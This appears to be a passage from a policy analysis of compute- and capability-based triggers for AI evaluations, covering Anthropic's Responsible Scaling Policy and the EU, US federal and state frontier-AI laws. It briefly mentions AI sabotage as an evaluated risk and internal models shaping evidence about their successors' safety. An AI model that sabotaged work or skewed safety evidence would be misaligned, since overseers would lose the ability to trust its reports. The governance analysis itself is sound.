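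Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) is more precise. It says that effective compute has increased by a factor of K when a pretrained model improves on relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would with K times the training compute. A developer can read K off the baseline method's scaling curve, as Rathi and Radford did for the effect of a data filter. Anthropic planned to use a weighted combination of datasets related to its danger thresholds, such as coding and science, instead of one general test set.

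K therefore reflects improvements in algorithms and training text that a FLOP count would not, provided those improvements show up on the chosen datasets. However, nobody can measure K before training starts. Version 1.0 required internal forecasts before each run, including the likelihood that the model would reach the next safety level, but only to inform executives and the board. The audit before training that Sharkey and colleagues wanted would need forecasts to have consequences beyond informing them.

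A screening test, if sensitive enough, can reasonably determine whether a model needs a full capability assessment, because the full assessment takes much more effort. This holds even though measuring capability to decide whether to measure it again may seem circular. Under version 2.2, a preliminary assessment uses automated tests to determine whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one to have a full assessment. If it is, Anthropic has to work out the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, test for the skills involved, and try to draw out those skills from a version without safety training.

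If the screening test measures loss, it may not be sensitive enough. Quadrupling Chinchilla's training compute by doubling both its parameters and its training tokens would lower its loss from 1.974 to 1.939, a drop of less than 2%, according to the corrected scaling law. If the baseline curve is off by 0.8%, the average error that Videau and colleagues found within the range of the fit, a true fourfold increase could look like anything from a twofold to a ninefold one. A company can fit a more accurate curve to its own models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but small errors in loss still produce large errors in K.

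Anthropic called the tracking of effective compute an open research question in version 2.2, described the concept as fairly new, and reserved the right to replace it with a similar metric.

### The calendar as a second trigger

Version 2.2 measures K on pretrained models, so K excludes improvements made after pretraining. Anthropic had no metric for gains from fine-tuning, better prompts or software that lets a model act in many steps, so it used time instead. A full assessment became due once six months' worth of these improvements had accumulated, even if K was below four.

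The six-month trigger is a crude proxy for capability gains. R1-Zero's gain came from reinforcement learning alone. If a developer made a gain that large two months after its last full assessment, neither trigger would require a new one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, could still order an assessment at any time. That discretion is useful, but it depends on someone recognising that the gain matters.

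The interval was three months until October 2024. Anthropic completed its last evaluations under the old rule three days late, and used the extra time to improve its methods for drawing out the model's abilities. It also justified the change more generally, saying that testing every three months forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones and left too little time to improve the methods. This is a fair argument, because a test that underestimates a model can do more harm than one that comes some weeks later, since the company will rely on the wrong result until the next test. But a longer interval also lets more improvement go undetected.

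### How often a fourfold rule applies

If training compute grows by a factor g each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor a, effective compute grows by ga. The time until it has grown by a factor m, in months, is

t = 12 × ln m / ln(ga)

The table gives the waiting time for three intervals, assuming that a developer's training compute grows fivefold a year. The first column of results ignores gains in efficiency, as a rule based on raw FLOP would. A threefold yearly gain is close to the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues for 2012 to 2023, and a sixfold gain is the later estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues.

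| Increase that requires a test | No efficiency gain | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Efficiency grows 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5.2 months | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
| 4-fold | 10.3 months | 6.1 months | 4.9 months |
| 6-fold | 13.4 months | 7.9 months | 6.3 months |

At these rates, a fourfold rule requires a test about every five or six months, while the same rule applied to raw FLOP would allow more than ten months between tests. Effective compute would roughly double in three months, so the original three-month limit would nearly always have required a test before the fourfold rule did. After the limit was extended to six months, the two triggers were about equally strict. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, effective compute rises 5.5-fold in six months, and a developer relying on the calendar alone would use up almost all of a sixfold buffer between tests.

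These figures are uncertain because the rate of efficiency gain is uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues gave a range of 1 to 50 for the yearly gain, so a fourfold increase could take anywhere from three to ten months. A company that measures K directly can apply the rule without knowing the rate, but it needs some idea of the rate to plan its staff and computing time.

The formula also assumes smooth growth, whereas developers train models in separate runs of very different sizes. If a new model will end with 20 times the effective compute of the last one assessed, version 1.0 would require tests at 4 and 16 times that amount, or 20% and 80% of the way through the run. The early test is awkward because a partly trained model has not had its usual post-training, and its performance may not follow the curve for finished models. Anthropic therefore committed to fine-tuning models mid-run before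 testing them, and relied on the buffer to cover the remaining error.

Version 2.2 also used effective compute to limit training. If a model tested just below a danger threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could restrict further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the stronger safeguards were in place. If a model had already reached a threshold that required stronger security and Anthropic could not yet provide it, the company would not train another model with equal or greater effective compute. An error in K could therefore affect whether training went ahead, as well as when testing began.

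### The rule applied to Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) describes how the company applied the rule to Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025 as an update of Claude Opus 4, which it had described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) in May. Anthropic judged that the new model met neither criterion, because effective compute had not risen fourfold on tests in risk-relevant domains and six months of other improvements had not accumulated. The policy therefore did not require new evaluations, but Anthropic ran automated tests to track the model's progress and check its safety assumptions.

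The fourfold rule is proportionate, because a developer that had to repeat a month of expert testing for each minor update would have less time for the models that need it. A company also cannot avoid the rule by releasing many small updates, because the rule compares each new model with the last one that had a full assessment. Three updates that each raise effective compute 1.7-fold together raise it 4.9-fold, so the third would require a new assessment.

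However, Anthropic gave no value for K when it explained the decision. Readers cannot tell whether Opus 4.1 had 1.2 or 3.8 times the effective compute of Opus 4, or how the company weighted coding against science, so they had to trust its judgement about whether a model had reached the fourfold threshold.

### Version 3 and "significantly more capable"

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is built around Risk Reports, public documents that assess the dangers of the company's models together with the safeguards in place. In version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, no fourfold trigger remains. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months and a separate analysis of an individual model in two circumstances:

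- It publicly releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, automated research and development, and sabotage by an AI system in a position to do serious damage.
- It determines that a model in use inside the company could pose risks of sabotage or automated research well above those of all the models already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

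| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger based on capability | 4-fold increase in effective compute | 4-fold increase in effective compute on risk-relevant tasks | A "significantly more capable" model, or significantly greater internal risks |
| Trigger based on time | 3 months | 6 months | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months |
| Margin before danger | 6-fold buffer | Informal forecasts | No fixed figure |
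| What the trigger requires | Tests for dangerous capabilities | A full assessment | A published analysis |

Anthropic does not define "significantly more capable" numerically or specify the tasks on which it compares models. The trigger also comes later than it used to. Version 1.0 required tests at set points during training, whereas the separate analyses in version 3.4 are triggered by public release or use within the company, when a model already has most of its abilities. However, version 3.4 puts more emphasis on use within the company, where a capable model might help to train its successors or produce the evidence about their safety.

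Anthropic has given reasons for several of its changes, but not for this one. In the change log, it explains the move from three months to six and the end of the sixfold buffer. For version 3.0, it refers readers to the announcement, which does not mention the fourfold interval. Anthropic does say there that it had found fixed capability levels far more ambiguous than it expected. It also says that its models now passed most of the quick and easy tests of biological knowledge, so those tests could no longer support a strong argument that the risk was low. A test that a model already passes also can't measure another fourfold improvement, but loss on scientific text still could, so this difficulty alone would not have made the old rule unworkable.

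Removing the numerical threshold matters most if progress speeds up. To explain what it would mean for AI to double the rate of progress, version 3.4 gives an example of normal progress in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate would fit two years of that progress into one, for an 81-fold increase. A fourfold rule would adjust automatically, with the time between evaluations falling from 7.6 months to 3.8. A calendar schedule would stay the same while effective compute grew ninefold in six months, more than the entire old buffer. Under version 3.4, the company would have to notice the acceleration and publish the separate analyses between scheduled dates.

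Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 uses the newer kind of comparison. Anthropic evaluated the model for chemical and biological weapons, automated research and sabotage, and concluded that it did not go beyond Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was still somewhat better than its predecessor on most tests of attacking computer networks. Comparing a release with the most capable model is a sensible way to decide whether it adds a new kind of danger, but it is less suitable for a model with an unusual mix of abilities, which may be weaker overall and still the strongest at one dangerous task.

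Anthropic itself decides whether a model is significantly more capable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes the greater transparency of the Risk Reports but points out that they still largely rely on self-reporting. Version 3.4 requires outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, asks for it, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. The old rule's trigger was not much easier for outsiders to check, as Opus 4.1 illustrates. A published K, with the datasets and weights behind it, would have given them something to examine.

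### Changes in training data

Versions 1.0, 2.2 and 3.4 of the policy do not require new evaluations when the content of the training data changes. The policy does address data in other contexts. In 2023 Anthropic wanted to filter harmful material out of customers' fine-tuning data and to replace any test task that a model had memorised from its training data. In version 3.4 it plans to log all critical development work and have AI systems search the logs for problems, including training data that conflict with the published principles that shape its models. This search concerns the values a model might learn and does not determine when Anthropic tests the model's capabilities.

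A change in data can therefore lead to an evaluation only if it shows up in the measured capabilities, or if somebody uses their discretion. Whether it shows up depends heavily on the choice of datasets. Version 1.0 gave loss on a test set as an example of a measure. If the test set were general text, this loss would not have shown the difference between the earlier example's models with and without code. Version 2.2 would have shown it because its datasets include coding.

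A weighted combination can still hide a large change in one subject. Rathi and Radford found that a document filter for medical text cut their largest model's effective compute on medicine by a factor of about 30. If a developer used such a filter for a dangerous subject and then dropped it for the next model, with everything else unchanged, effective compute on that subject would rise 30-fold in a single step, five times Anthropic's original buffer. Assume for simplicity that the combined figure, K, is a weighted geometric mean of the gains in each subject. If the subject has half the weight, K is 30^0.5, or 5.5, and the fourfold rule requires an assessment. If it has a tenth of the weight, K is only 30^0.1, or 1.4, which is too small to require one.

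The developer could fix part of this by calculating K separately for each dangerous subject and acting on the highest value. But it can measure K only once training is under way, and a good test may not exist for every subject. The developer knows before training begins whether it has removed a filter or added a large collection of scientific papers. Treating that decision as a trigger, as Sharkey and colleagues recommend, would let the auditors prepare the right tests before the model learns the material.

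## Compute and data criteria in European and American law

Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have counted raw training compute, with no multiplier for algorithmic efficiency, because a court has to be able to tell which developers a statute covers. The statute binds those developers, whereas Anthropic was free to drop its fourfold rule. Training data content plays a much smaller part than compute in European and American rules.

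### Why laws count FLOP

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the case for using training compute as a legal criterion. A developer can calculate training compute from the planned numbers of parameters and tokens, so a legal duty can begin before the model exists. The calculation takes little effort and gives a single number. The rule is also hard to evade, because with a given method a smaller training run produces a weaker model.

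Outsiders can check how much compute a training run used without seeing the model or its data, because a company that rents out processors knows how many a customer used and for how long. An Nvidia A100 processor can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore occupy about 5,300 of them for ten weeks, and longer in practice because processors do not always run at full speed.

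Training compute also rises with a developer's budget. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the processors for a training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million at 10²⁶, so a high threshold exempts universities and most small companies.

The weakness of compute thresholds is that compute tracks risk even more loosely than it tracks capabilities. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk" and conclude that a threshold should serve only as a first filter. A developer that crosses it should have to notify the regulator and examine the model, and the results should determine which safeguards the law requires. Some precautions, such as strong security around a large training run, can depend on compute alone if the developer may drop them once the model proves harmless. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online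 platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, without assuming that every such platform is harmful.

Pistillo and colleagues take the same view in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, describing a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". They add that compute could matter even where no statute sets a threshold, for example if it is used in a lawsuit as evidence that a developer should have foreseen a harm.

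Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than raw compute, but they advise regulators not to use it for now. Researchers have not agreed on which performance to measure, at what stage of a model's life, or with what kind of prompting. A developer could lower the figure by making a model do badly on the chosen tests, and a regulator might need access to company secrets to verify it. No one can measure it before training, either. Heim and Koessler think it suits a company's internal rules, and give Anthropic's as an example.

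A compute figure also partly reflects how much training data a developer used, but not the quality of the data, for which there is no standard measure. A compute threshold therefore covers only part of effective compute and hardly any of training data content, the two inputs Apollo Research identifies.

Heim and Koessler would also count only pretraining compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and that developers would otherwise have to recount too often, because they and their customers fine-tune the same model many times. The EU and the three American states with such laws count later training as well. Counting it has become more important as developers have expanded reinforcement learning, but even a full count may rise by only a few percent when a model improves greatly, as with R1-Zero.

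### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to qualify if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. This total includes compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, according to Recital 111, an explanatory passage of the Act.

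The provider, usually the developer, must notify the European Commission within two weeks if a model crosses the threshold or is going to. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. Heim and Koessler consider this option essential to the threshold's role as a filter.

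The Commission can also classify a model that is below 10²⁵ FLOP. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality and size of the data set
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- the model's capabilities
- its reach among businesses, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

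The Commission might need this power for a model like DeepSeek-R1. Its pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch AI's high estimate for its reinforcement learning adds 6 × 10²³. The total is about two fifths of the threshold, yet DeepSeek-R1 solved far more competition mathematics problems than GPT-4o.

The data criterion in Annex XIII is vague. It sets no level of quality or size at which the Commission must act, and quality is a broader idea than hazardous content. If a developer kept a model below 10²⁵ FLOP but stopped filtering weapons material out of its training data, that change would not require it to notify the Commission. The Commission would have to learn of the change some other way and decide that it mattered.

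Lawmakers and regulators must also decide when a modified model counts as a new one. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission took the view that a company modifying another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁵ FLOP. If the original developer trains the model further, it still counts as the same model, and the developer's existing duties continue. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used a fixed threshold instead. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have counted as a separate covered model.

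Both rules measure a change to a model by the compute it takes, which is a poor measure of how much the training content changed. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore hazardous knowledge using only 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. A company that succeeded with a similar share of tokens on a leading open-weight model would use far less than a third of the original compute.

The AI Act addresses training content more directly through a disclosure rule. Every provider of a general-purpose model, whatever the model's training compute, must publish a summary of the content used in training. The Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. The summary is meant largely for copyright holders and others who want to know whether a developer used their material. An auditor might learn from its description of the main data sources that a developer has added a collection of scientific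 papers, but not which hazardous documents a filter missed.

### Biological sequences in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 connected compute and training data more closely than any of the later laws. Its threshold was 10²⁶ operations for most models, but 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA sequences. Developers of models above these thresholds had to inform the government about current and planned training, report how they protected their models from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025.

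The difference between the thresholds is easy to see with Evo 2, the DNA model. By the 6ND formula, the version with 40 billion parameters and 9 trillion letters of training data took roughly

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) = 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Evo 2's training compute is about 20 times the American biological threshold, but a fiftieth of the general American threshold and less than a quarter of the EU's. Under a rule that did not depend on the content of training data, Evo 2 would have counted as a minor model.

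Heim and Koessler were unsure whether the lower threshold made sense. A compute threshold depends on a strong relationship between compute and risk, and there was little research on scaling laws in biology. Data quality also matters much more for specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict protein structure, than for general-purpose models. These tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them might apply to many laboratories. Heim and Koessler thought a threshold more plausible for large models trained on a wide range of biological sequences. As of July 2024, they knew of one model estimated to have reached 10²³.

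The order also did not say what percentage of the training data had to be biological sequences for a model to count as trained "primarily" on them, so a developer could not be certain how a model trained half on sequences and half on ordinary text would be classified. Because papers about biology are not sequence data, a language model trained on a large library of virology papers would have been subject to the general threshold, however much it had learned about pathogens. The order nevertheless showed that a law can take account of content without measuring quality, by naming a type of data and setting a separate compute threshold for it.

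### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have since passed laws on the most advanced models. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December, and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the signing of the amended version to 27 March 2026. Illinois enacted Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but many of the Illinois law's duties start a year later.

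All three apply to a "frontier model", a general-purpose model trained on broad data using more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the compute threshold today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

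A company that builds on somebody else's model is generally outside these laws. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists companies that only use, host or license such models, or build applications on them, as exempt in New York. Fine-tuning is a harder case because the result inherits all the compute that went into the original. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as someone who has used or intends to use at least the threshold amount of compute to train the model. A company that adds a little training to a very large open model does not seem to meet that definition.

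The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered frontier models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and had a compute cost of more than $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes. It also covered smaller models distilled from such a frontier model if their compute cost exceeded $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. The amended act adopted California's definition of a model instead.

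The distillation clause addressed a gap, but its $5 million cost threshold would probably have made it ineffective. Training DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model on its teacher's examples took about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which costs less than $2,000 at Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer could have distilled a covered model at a similar cost, far below the threshold.

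The table compares what brings a developer under each law and what then requires a new assessment or report.

| | What brings a developer under the law | What a new or changed model requires | What the calendar requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP, or one the Commission classifies using Annex XIII | Notification of a model that reaches the threshold, then evaluation and risk assessment | No fixed interval for evaluations |
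| California SB 53 | A model above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | A public report on a new or substantially modified model | Yearly review of the safety framework; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

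The public report is the closest the state laws come to an examination triggered by a particular model. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) explains that a developer must post it before making a new frontier model available to others. Under the New York and Illinois acts, large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The report is due at release, much later than the pre-training audit that Sharkey and colleagues wanted. The summaries of risk from internal use can come earlier, but they still concern a model that already exists.

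A separate, existing California law, as summarised in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data each time they release or substantially modify a system. It does not require anyone to test the model when the data change.

### Independent audits in Illinois

An early version of California's bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. New York's act does not require audits either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies Illinois's audit requirement as the most significant difference between its law and those of the other two states.

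Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as one if that is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that fails to have the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

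This is an audit of compliance. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially followed the act's requirements, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The act does not require the auditor to test a model for dangerous capabilities. This would count as an audit in the narrower sense of a check against an agreed standard, but a developer could pass with a model that is more dangerous than the developer's own tests indicated.

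The developer largely sets the standard. New York and Illinois both require a large developer to publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, what prompts it to update the framework, and how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new public report. Neither act defines a substantial modification in terms of compute, capability or data.

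A developer can therefore choose a vague criterion, such as Anthropic's "significantly more capable", or commit to a new report after a fourfold increase in effective compute or whenever it removes a data filter. A developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalties, so this voluntary commitment would become enforceable. In Illinois, an independent auditor would also check it each year. But the penalties give developers good reason to avoid precise commitments, so a legislature that wanted Apollo Research's triggers would have to write them into the act.

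### How a fixed threshold drifts

A number in a statute stays the same while training methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor a each year, a model trained with T FLOP after t years performs as well as one that would have needed

T × aᵗ

at the start. With a threefold gain each year, 10²⁵ FLOP after three years achieves what 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP did originally. To keep covering models of the original capability, the law would need a threshold of 10²⁵/27, or 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The result depends strongly on the rate, and the estimates by Ho and colleagues range widely even between their two central values.

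| Yearly efficiency gain | What 10²⁵ FLOP can do after three years, in original FLOP | Threshold that would cover the original capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.1 × 10²³ |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 6-fold | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 × 10²² |

Lowering the threshold by this much would bring in many more developers. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a given sum can buy doubles every 2.1 years, so the same training run would cost about 37% as much after three years. A run of 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP would then cost about $100,000, compared with $7 million for the original 10²⁵. To keep supervising the same level of capability, the regulator would have to supervise university departments and small start-ups.

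The compute used to train leading models, by contrast, grows fourfold each year, according to Heim and Koessler. At that rate it rises 64-fold in three years, so a threshold set at the frontier ends up far below it. Whether a threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to regulate a fixed ability, such as giving useful help with a weapon, better methods are a reason to lower the threshold. If it is to regulate the most advanced models of the day, whose abilities are hardest to predict, the threshold should rise with the frontier. Heim and Koessler read the AI Act as aimed at the most advanced models, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with them.

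A legislature might also raise a threshold if tests show that models just above it are harmless, or if society learns to defend itself against them. It could also tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, for example at a tenth of its compute, so that the threshold rises automatically. The law would then stop covering a dangerous model once larger runs had pushed the threshold above that model's compute, even if nobody had found a defence against it.

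The laws differ in how easily their compute thresholds can be changed. The AI Act allows the Commission to amend its threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, as algorithms and hardware improve. An earlier version of California's bill would have let the Attorney General periodically update the definition of a covered model, but legislators dropped that provision. New York and Illinois require a state agency to report each year, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively, on any updates to the act that it recommends.

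### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), questions whether training compute is a good enough proxy for risk to base regulation on, and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. The effects of data and post-training give her first point considerable support.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about the purpose of thresholds and describes the existing rules inaccurately. They concede, citing Hooker, that compute is a crude proxy for risk. But under the AI Act a provider can contest the presumption, and under the executive order the main duty was to report, so the developer of a harmless model above the threshold faces some tests and paperwork. They expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. They also argue that the proposed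 alternatives are harder to measure early, when a first filter is needed.

This answer works well for models that cross the threshold unnecessarily. It is much weaker for dangerous models that stay below the threshold, because they never reach the later stages of the process. Heim and Koessler suggest that other kinds of regulation would partly cover these models. They also expected in 2024 that post-training would not let a model overtake others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. Results published later that year showed that o1's gain on difficult science questions was equivalent to roughly a 260-fold increase in compute, by the crude estimate given earlier.

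Hooker's warning about obsolescence applies most strongly to the state laws. The Commission can keep its threshold current if it acts promptly, while one written into a state law's definitions may go unchanged for years. As more developers pass 10²⁶ operations, the revenue test will increasingly determine which of them have the full set of duties.

### Regulating the developer

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating AI developers instead of models. A law would apply to companies that meet a test of size or activity, such as how much they spend on AI research and development. The idea fits the evidence that a model's abilities depend on much more than its final training run. Regulators could oversee a company's experiments, security, synthetic data and use of unreleased models, and a company could not escape the law by training its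 next model more efficiently.

The state laws' frameworks cover internal governance, security and internal use, and the laws' heaviest duties depend on revenue. But the revenue test applies in addition to the compute test, so a company with billions in revenue has no duties under these provisions if it has never trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A well-funded start-up could also pay to train such a model before it had many customers, and its low revenue would then leave it with only the lighter duties of an ordinary frontier developer.

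One reply to the proposal is that small developers can matter. The California legislature's findings in SB 53, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then require further legislation. A test based on spending would miss such companies, as a compute threshold does, because both select developers that spend heavily. Heim and Koessler had already listed the close relationship between compute and cost among the advantages of a compute threshold, which suggests that the two tests would often select the same companies.

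The proposal has a clear advantage when a large company finds a cheap way to make its models more capable, because the company is already under supervision. The regulator still has to decide which of the company's models to examine and when. If it reviews the company only once a year, it could take many months to notice a new filter setting or a successful round of reinforcement learning. A law based on the developer would therefore still need triggers for examining individual models, which could cover changes in data as well as gains in capability.
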